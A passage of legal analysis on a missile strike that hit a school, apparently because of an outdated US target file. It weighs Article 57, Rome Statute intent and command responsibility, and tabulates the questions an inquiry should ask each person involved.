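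The Just Security analysis took a middle position in the spring. It thought the failure to verify a fixed site was hard to reconcile with Article 57 when recent images were readily available, but that a mistake based on an old database fell well short of the intent the Rome Statute requires. It considered prosecution more realistic under American military law, where negligent dereliction of duty is an offence. Human Rights Watch (2026) also rejected the idea of a "blameless mistake", even if nobody had deliberately attacked a school.

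According to that analysis, which predates the reports of ignored warnings, commanders were unlikely to bear criminal responsibility for their subordinates' failures unless someone had specifically warned them about the misclassification. A general alert that a file is old is weaker than a message that the building is now a school, so the wording of the warnings matters, and so does who dismissed them.

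An inquiry should put the reasonable commander's questions to each person who could have prevented the strike.

| Who | What the inquiry should ask |
| --- | --- |
| The analyst who recorded the change in 2019 | Who could read the note, and did anyone have a duty to act on it? |
| The managers of the target database | Did they know how old this file was, and what did they do about overdue reviews? |
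| The officers who prepared the strike | Did they see an alert, and could they have compared images before the war began? |
| The commander who approved it | What did the screen show, how long did the commander have, and did anyone mention a school? |
| Those controlling the later missiles | Did anyone look at the result of the first impact, and could anyone still stop the next? |

The last question is especially important because pupils may have died after the first impact. According to Just Security, the school's principal responded to that impact by moving pupils into a prayer room and calling their parents, and the next missile hit that room. Just Security counts three missiles, while the UN mission counted two on the school. If the crews launched them close together, nobody may have had a chance to reconsider. If someone saw the first impact, the duty to call off an attack on a civilian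 object applied at once.

The commander's mistake could have been reasonable if the file looked current, no warning reached the approval screen and the staff had a reliable record of checking their data. The United States would still very probably have breached its duty to take precautions, because its forces had years to correct the file and could have checked a fixed building before the first day of a planned campaign. If the commander saw the warning and approved the strike to save time, the mistake was at least careless, and a prosecutor could argue that it was reckless.
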